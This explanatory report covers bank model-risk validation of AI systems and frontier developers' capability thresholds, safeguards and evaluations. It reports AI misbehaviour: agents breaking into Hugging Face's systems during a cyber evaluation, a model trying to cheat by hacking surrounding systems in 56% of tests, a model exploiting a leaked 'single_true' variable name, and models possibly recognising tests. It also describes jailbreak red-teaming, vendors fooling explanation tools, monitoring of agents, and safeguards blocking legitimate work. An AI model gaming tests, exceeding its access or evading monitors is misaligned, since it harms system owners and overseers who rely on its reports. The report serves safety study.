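In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve accepts that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than examining the model's theory. The 2011 guidance already advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a vendor withheld its code. Validators can also limit what the bank uses the model for.

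Benchmarking often means building a simple model that does the same job. For credit, the usual choice is logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors in a formula that fits on one page. If the two models disagree about 400 of 10,000 applicants, the validator can review those 400 files. The comparison also shows how much accuracy the bank gains from the more complex model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that combinations of decision trees beat logistic regression on typical credit data by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". A bank could reasonably give up that margin for a model its staff can understand.

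A bank can run sensitivity tests and limit a model's use without access to the model's workings. In a sensitivity test, the validator changes one fact in an application, submits it again and compares the results. The bank can also limit which applicants it scores. If most of the borrowers in the vendor's data were salaried people who wanted less than $50,000, the bank can refuse to use the score for anyone else. This makes unexpected results less likely, though the bank still won't know how the model works.

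Interpretability measures are meant to identify which inputs drove a decision. The most common in credit is SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of default for the average applicant and 40% for an applicant who has missed two payments and has a low credit limit. SHAP divides the 30-percentage-point difference between those two facts. The model would predict 30% if only the missed payments were known and 14% if only the low limit were known. If the missed payments are considered first, they add 20 points and the limit adds 10. If the limit is considered first, it adds 4 points and the missed payments add 26. SHAP averages the two orders, attributing 23 points to the missed payments and 7 to the limit.

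LIME, another popular method, randomly changes an applicant's data, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. Because the changes are random, a second run may produce a different explanation of the same decision.

### How far to trust an explanation

US lenders must give specific reasons to people they refuse, so an unreliable explanation can become a legal problem. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested how stable SHAP's explanations are by training 100 models to predict default, using 2005 records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The models differed only in the random numbers used in training. They were almost equally accurate, but SHAP's explanations of them sometimes differed.

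The explanations agreed about the most important factors. The customer's credit limit ranked first out of 79 factors in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. The ranks of factors in the middle varied much more. One of these factors, whether the customer was carrying over a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The overall measure of agreement was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high overall score can hide unstable ranks for individual factors. Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender gives customers an unstable factor as a reason.

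SHAP may have described each of the 100 models correctly, since the models themselves differed. Either way, a bank that retrains its model every year could give similar applicants different reasons from one year to the next, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. The study used one dataset and one type of model, and it ranked factors across all customers, so it gives only indirect evidence about the explanation any one person would receive.

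Deliberate deception by a vendor is harder to rule out. SHAP and LIME both work by submitting altered cases to the model, many of them unrealistic. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* cites research showing that an adversary can exploit this with a model that behaves properly on the unrealistic cases and unfairly on real applicants. The paper treats a SHAP result as evidence about a model, not as a record of its reasoning. A validator who suspects a vendor of hiding something would therefore do better to test the model with real past applications.

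The evidence is more discouraging for language models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one example, a model explained a short program 30 times and misstated the range of numbers the program could produce in 26 of them. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. This showed that the names had caused the error, without anyone having to look inside the model.

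They then tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI predictor saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and judged whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. This held for predictors from three companies, and after considerable effort to make better use of the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but in cases where there was an effect, one tool's output contained an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time. Some of the researchers had helped create two of the tools, so bias towards this result seems unlikely.

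The finding has limits. Similar tools have helped investigators discover hidden behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and better tools may find what these missed. The predictor was also not allowed to experiment on the model. A bank can experiment, which is probably the most useful lesson for its validators. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each complete investigation. A bank can use the same method even if it can only send questions to a vendor's model, whereas the three tools require access to the model's internals.

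*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) describes checking a language model's explanation of a credit decision against SHAP, which is better practice than relying on the explanation alone. A mismatch gives a validator something to investigate, though it doesn't show which account is wrong. Models may also lack special insight into themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained small models to predict their own behaviour, a different model trained on the same data predicted it equally well.

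### Validating the card-dispute agent

The bank's validator starts with conceptual soundness but soon gets stuck. She can criticise the theory of how prices move that underlies a value-at-risk model, but no comparable theory explains why a model trained on vast amounts of text should decide card disputes correctly. The developer also will not show her the training data or the design. She can still review everything the bank added: the instructions, the documents the agent may consult, and the order in which it gathers evidence. If the bank has instructed the agent to believe a merchant who produces a signed receipt, she can ask what happens when the signature is forged.

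For the rest, she depends on what the vendor will supply. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, has reference material on model risk that lists what a bank's policy may require from a vendor, including evidence of how it developed the model, test results, documented limitations and continuing performance reports. A small credit-scoring company that wants the bank's business will probably provide these. The developer of a frontier model has many larger customers and may offer only its public documents. Those may describe in detail how it tested for help with biological weapons but contain nothing about refunds. The 2011 guidance also called for banks to plan for losing a vendor, which here means keeping enough staff who can decide disputes by hand.

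Outcomes analysis has a different problem, because a dispute may have no single right answer. Software can check that the refund matches the purchase, goes to the right account and arrives before the legal deadline, but whether a sofa was "not as described" is a matter of judgment. The bank could give 500 past disputes to two experienced employees, who decide each one independently. If they agree on 460 and the agent reaches the same decision in 437 of those (95%), the validator can read the other 23. The 40 disputes on which the employees differ are better evidence about the bank's policy than about the agent.

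She cannot rely on complaints in place of this exercise. Customers may complain when the agent wrongly refuses their claims, but they have no reason to complain about refunds they did not deserve, so an agent that paid every claim would appear to perform well.

Monitoring has to account for a model that can change without the bank changing it. The nightly test on 300 settled disputes, which allows three changed answers, has the same weakness as the Basel zones. A language model may answer the same question differently on different nights even if nobody has altered it. If this happens in 0.5% of disputes, the test will raise a false alarm on about 6.5% of nights, or roughly twice a month. If an update changes the agent's answer in 2% of disputes, the test will miss it about 15% of the time. Using more disputes would reduce both errors, as would measuring the agent's ordinary variation before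 choosing the number that triggers an alarm.

Sensitivity tests work well on the agent and can reveal unfair treatment that would not show up in an accuracy figure. The validator might take a customer's letter from a dispute about a missing parcel, add spelling mistakes without changing the facts, and run the agent 30 times on each version. If the agent refuses the claim 3 times with the original letter and 12 times with the misspelled one, she has found a fault that the bank must correct, and she did not need to know its cause to find it.

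Use beyond the tested purpose is a greater danger than it was with older models. The dispute agent can answer a question about a mortgage, which a value-at-risk model cannot, and a customer already writing to it about a purchase may well ask one. An employee who sees it handle consumer disputes well may also start forwarding disputes from small businesses, which have different legal rights. The Federal Reserve advises banks that extend a model's use to consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and to review their controls. A bank can do this only if it notices the new use, so it should block requests outside the tested purpose in software and review any that get through.

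Effective challenge is possible here, but it is more limited. A validator with real influence could once send a model back to the colleagues who built it. The dispute agent's validator cannot make the outside developer change the model, so she can only force changes in how the bank uses it, for example by lowering the refund limit or delaying an update.

### Does the old guidance extend to the new systems?

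Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. He was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*). Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes the narrower point that banks must address the risks of generative AI whether or not regulators have written guidance for it.

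The 2011 text gives this view some support. Effective challenge, limits on use and demands for a vendor's evidence apply whether a model produces a number or a letter. The Federal Reserve also wrote that qualitative methods outside its definition of a model should go through a rigorous control process.

That last remark can also support the opposing view. The 2011 definition covered only methods with quantitative output, so an agent that decides whether a sofa was "not as described" arguably never fell within it. The opinion piece in American Banker on the guidance's unanswered questions argues that supervisors built SR 11-7 for predictable statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models slowed careful banks down. It therefore welcomes the exclusion but objects that nothing replaced the old framework. The OCC has since partly filled that gap with its framework for examiners.

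The same piece raises the harder objection that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with an owner and a validator, whereas agents may work in networks where one agent treats another's mistake as evidence. This is partly unfair, because the 2011 guidance told banks to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them, and to consider risk across all their models together. Still, a validator in 2011 could usually list the models that received a particular number. If the dispute agent writes a note that a customer "has a history of false claims", any agent that later reads her file may act on it.

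The disagreement is largely about what a bank should do when it cannot carry out part of a validation. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should record the gap, tell senior management and add compensating controls. But the guidance was mainly concerned with new models and scarce data, where the gap might close in time. When the developer of a frontier model keeps its design secret, the gap in assessing conceptual soundness is permanent, and every bank that buys the model has the same one. A bank that insisted on closing it could not use the model.

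A bank that goes ahead can still use the tests it can run to decide how much money to put at risk. If 300 tests produce no misdirected refunds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of misdirected refunds is about 1%. With 10,000 disputes a month and a refund limit of $500, the bank could be losing up to $50,000 a month to a failure that never appeared in testing. If the head of card services wants to raise the refund limit to $5,000, the validator can ask for 3,000 clean tests first, which would keep the possible loss at $50,000.

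## How measured capabilities set the safeguards

A validator who asks for 3,000 clean tests before the refund limit rises ties the bank's exposure to test results. Frontier developers similarly tie a model's safeguards to its test results, before release and, at the highest capability levels, during development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

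A *risk indicator* measures how much a model could help to cause a particular harm, and a *control indicator* measures how well the safeguards against that harm work. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must pass its own. To apply this rule, a developer describes a threat, sets a threshold, tests the model, allows a margin for error, chooses and tests safeguards, and decides whether to accept the residual risk.

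### From a threat to a threshold

A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what the AI model would contribute. Suppose the developer behind the bank's dispute agent worries about criminals who want to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. They can already buy a stolen password and write a threatening letter, but they don't know how to get from one nurse's laptop to the computers that hold the records. The developer should therefore test whether the model can do that step, because a quiz on computer security would be a much weaker measure of the danger.

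Developers set thresholds for only some harms. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, measure the ability, and show that the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

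The date in that test matters because if a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, ten models in a row could each add a little danger without any of them crossing a threshold. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Google measures a model's help against a world without generative AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous*).

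The developer now has to set a measurable threshold based on its threat model. It builds 200 simulated hospital networks and decides that a model able to break into half of them unaided would give unskilled criminals serious help. The 50% threshold is a judgment, because nobody knows exactly how well success on a simulated network predicts success against a real hospital.

The test should draw out the most the model can do, which is called *elicitation*, because criminals will try hard to do the same. One simple technique is to let the model try each task several times. A model that breaks into a network on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a criminal may need only one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques of this kind, although it thought those tests were unlikely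 to have badly underestimated its models.

### The safety margin

The hypothetical developer's model breaks into 68 of the 200 networks, or 34%. That is well below 50%, but the score may understate what criminals could soon do with the model, so the developer allows a margin of 20 points. Six of those points are for chance, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would score 44% or less about one time in twenty. Another 5 are for prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of. The last 9 are for the three months of training before the next test, since the model's score has been rising by 3 points a month.

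The rule can then be written as:

If *R* ≥ *T* − *M*, then *C* ≥ *K*.

Here *R* is the model's score, *T* is the threshold and *M* is the margin. *C* is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop, and *K* is the share they must stop, which the developer sets at 98%. Since 34 is more than 50 − 20 = 30, the developer needs the safeguards now. Adding the three allowances together is cautious, because the developer is unlikely to need all of them at once. However, with a wide margin, the developer may spend months protecting a model that turns out not to need it.

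Anthropic's policy originally called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute* between a tested model and the threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both multiplies effective compute by nine. If a developer retests after every fourfold increase, it will test a model with the full buffer again before the model reaches the threshold.

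In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. It had found that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size, and it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Google's framework sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each of its main capability levels, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next scheduled assessment.

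### Testing the safeguards and accepting what remains

The right safeguards depend on the threat model. Filters and account suspensions can stop criminals who use the model as customers, but they do nothing against a thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights, so guarding against theft requires tight security. If the model might attack someone on its own initiative, the developer has to monitor the model itself.

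The invented developer trains its model to refuse help with attacks and adds a filter. It then hires a *red team*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They write 1,000 *jailbreaks*, requests designed to get past the safeguards, for instance by presenting an attack as homework or routine maintenance. The safeguards stop 963 of them, or 96.3%, which is too few. The developer improves the filter and asks for 1,000 new jailbreaks, because a filter that has learned the old ones will stop them. This time the safeguards stop all but 12, or 98.8%. The 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 1.9%, just under the 2% that the developer allows.

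Safeguards that pass the test still leave some risk. With a 1.2% failure rate, a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has a 70% chance of at least one success. If the developer suspends each account after five harmful requests, the chance falls to about 6% per account, but criminals can open new accounts. The attempts also may not be independent, because anyone who finds a *universal jailbreak*, which works on almost any request, can share it. An executive who sees only "98.8% blocked" doesn't have enough information to decide whether to accept the risk.

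A red team that finds little may be weak, so its performance needs to be compared with a benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared its findings with those of its *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The bounties ran against Anthropic's biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. In October, the company announced that it had met its goal of finding at least as much with its own method as all the bounty hunters together.

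Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. The assessment process in Google DeepMind (2025) also includes an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the company must explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which does not require the company to weigh benefits in the same way.

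### The three frameworks in late 2026

This table gives the three companies' thresholds in shortened form.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon | *High*: helps novices create known threats. *Critical*: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does all the work itself | Helps groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm; a lower level covers significant harm |
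| Cyberattacks | No threshold | *High*: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. *Critical*: the level OpenAI assigned to Astra | Helps with high-impact attacks on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | *High*: like a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. *Critical*: fully automated research | Substantially accelerates progress; separately, could replace any AI research team at Google |
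| A model acting against its developer | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe | Under research, with no threshold of its own | A lower level for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |

Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and that version appears to be current. In mid-November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August risk report. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to carry out the industry recommendations on its own, a change from earlier versions that is still disputed. It has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid, and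 instead wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

Anthropic makes its own argument in *Risk Reports*, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover all the models it has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. If Anthropic identifies such an internal model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about sabotage depends on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believes.

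The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. A model meets it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that AI which only keeps progress from slowing down does not count. For example, the threshold is not met if progress would have fallen to half its old rate and AI tools keep it at the old rate.

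On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner also reports that METR had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the unredacted August report, already close to the threshold of 2. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit, but requires a delay only in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot show that it has contained the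 risk.

OpenAI's framework is still version 2, from April 2025. It has three tracked categories, each with the two levels in the table. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Anthropic and OpenAI also set their highest thresholds for AI research at different rates of progress. One of OpenAI's signs that a model has reached Critical is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. With the same baseline of ninefold growth a year, a full year at that rate would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

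In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI plans to replace parts of this version. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

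Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and Rijo found it was still the newest in late September. It has five *critical capability levels* for severe harm and two new *tracked capability levels* for harm that is significant but less than severe. The tracked levels give Google a reason to add proportionate safeguards to a model that is far from catastrophic but could still help someone poison a building. Google also raised the security it recommends for models at the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, to protect those models from insiders and from thieves who don't work for a state. In October, Google used the framework in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety &amp; Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model's help with weapons against the critical and tracked levels separately.

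Under its framework, Google counts all versions that get their basic abilities from the same original training run as one model. The bank might retest its dispute agent after an update that Google does not regard as a new model.

### May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic grouped safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs). On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used that level. It applied these protections because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, although it had not established that the model could. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

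The rule worked this way because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. The first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, which the company worried could miss new dangers or raise unnecessary alarms. After the change, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else apply the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had started preparing long before. Its original policy, as Williams and Freund explain, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In October 2024 it published its plans for ASL-3, with four layers of protection against misuse:

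- *Access controls* match the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted researcher can have fewer restrictions.
- *Real-time classifiers* check requests and answers while the model is still writing.
- *Slower monitoring* uses a cheap model to pick out suspicious conversations and a stronger one to examine them.
- *Rapid response* finds new jailbreaks and repairs the weaknesses they exploit.

The security plans included requiring more than one person to approve any access to the weights and using fake weights to catch intruders. These plans did not bind the company. Its current policy commits it to keeping the ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now.

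Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The argument follows from the threat model, but an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

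Ruling out dangerous abilities has become harder since then. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold at the time, but found that the decision required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy did not yet require.

### August 2026: OpenAI and Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level; it had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, unaided, find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity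 in many well-defended systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protections for its weights. It also began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported the pause.

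The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated on 18 August that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the *inference* (running the model to produce output) it monitored.

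An incident that did not involve Astra caused one of that summer's training pauses. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

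The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards that such a model needs. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new standards but let some training and testing continue. On 18 August it reported that it had defined stronger security requirements and begun to introduce them. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when those requirements became complete enough to count as "specified", a term that a developer can interpret broadly.

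By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used two zero-days it had discovered during it. In other assessments by experts, Astra took control of a computer after the browser opened a single file, and it combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

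OpenAI then tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for the filters and account monitoring to catch. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack on their own initiative, by giving them very hard or impossible tasks and leaving a way to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, with production safeguards off for both. OpenAI did not report the number of tests alongside these figures, so readers can't use them to calculate an upper limit on how often Astra might try.

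OpenAI decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, but at first it restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning that the safeguards could block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. When they block work done through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. If the bank ran its dispute agent on Astra this way, a false alarm could leave a customer's case half finished, and the bank would need to notice before the legal deadline passed.

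### What the approach does well

Safeguards cost money and get in users' way, and capability thresholds help companies direct them to the models that most need them. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. OpenAI required its most extensive monitoring for Astra. This monitoring takes a fifth more computing power, which is easier to justify for Astra than for a model that can barely write a working program. If a company applied the same safeguards to every model, it would spend too much on weak models or protect strong ones too little.

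The approach also covers models before release. A model can do damage before it has any customers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It has since widened its monitoring.

Finally, a developer can act before anyone gets hurt. Outcomes analysis can't be done until there are outcomes to study, and no responsible company would wait for biological attacks to check its predictions. Anthropic activated ASL-3 based on test results it could not interpret with confidence, and declared its research threshold met based partly on a forecast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices like these, including whether developers will hold back a model "when something looks wrong".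 The if-then rule lets developers agree on what would look wrong before they have a finished model to sell.

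## How far capability tests can be trusted

The if-then rule can fail even if everyone follows it. Suppose the invented developer's model could break into 60% of the simulated hospital networks, but scored only 25% because the testers gave it poor tools. The rule requires safeguards only from 30%, so the developer releases the model without them. A bank validator would ask whether the test measures what criminals could do with the model, because the decision depends on that. The score can mislead for four reasons. Testers may not bring out the model's full ability, success on the test may not carry over to real harm, the test may be so easy that strong models all score about the same, and the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

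### Scores that are too low

Developers publish their test results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because the model might do more with other prompts, extra training, longer attempts or better tools.

Safety training also lowers scores. Astra refuses some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal earns no marks even if the model knows the answer and a jailbreak could get it. OpenAI therefore also reports what each score would be if every refusal counted as a success. These are the results of the four tests it uses for the High threshold in biology, with pass marks based on how well experts do:

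| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

*Tacit knowledge* is what people learn by doing a job or from colleagues, and rarely write down. Astra's score in that test is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60, with 6 mistakes and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. It needed 48 to reach the threshold, so it falls well short if refusals count as failures but passes easily if they count as successes. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra. It leaves refused questions out of its scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

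Counting every refusal as a success probably overstates the model's ability, because it would have got some of those questions wrong. A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its hardest biology tests, but the helpful-only version did not always do better. On one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI used the higher figure.

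### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

OpenAI chose the four tests because it believes learning laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, less than half of Astra's score. This result does not by itself show that a novice with such a model could do a virologist's work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, about four-fifths of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind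 and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, while software blocked AI tools for the other group.

The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

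The researchers chose success in all three middle tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without AI (6.6%) succeeded in all three. The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

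The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The trial could therefore easily miss a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten. A trial of this size would have detected that increase only about 36% of the time.

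Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

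The transcripts suggest part of the reason why models that beat experts on written tests helped novices so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Written tests also don't measure whether a novice can ask a good question. An expert who writes a test question has already picked out the relevant facts, but a novice looking at a failed experiment may not know which details to mention.

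### What the trial means for later models

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. A model that reliably chose the right DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles the novices faced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

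The organisers made the work easier than it would be for a criminal by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, and by simplifying some of the tasks. But participants could not study between sessions or work in a team, which made it harder. The trial tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about how much a model could help a trained biologist.

Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution five weeks before the trial began. The trial makes it more likely that this was a false alarm but does not establish it, because the results do not rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success, which many people would call significant help.

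A test can also be a poor measure of the narrow skill it was built for. OpenAI retired a test in which a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. The test was supposed to hide that there was always exactly one right answer, but a variable name in the software included "single_true", and some early versions of the model worked out what it meant. OpenAI also retired a DNA-design test that used other AI models' predictions to mark the answers. A high score might have meant only that the tested model had learned to copy those models' mistakes.

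### When every strong model passes

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so the test cannot show whether the next model is better.

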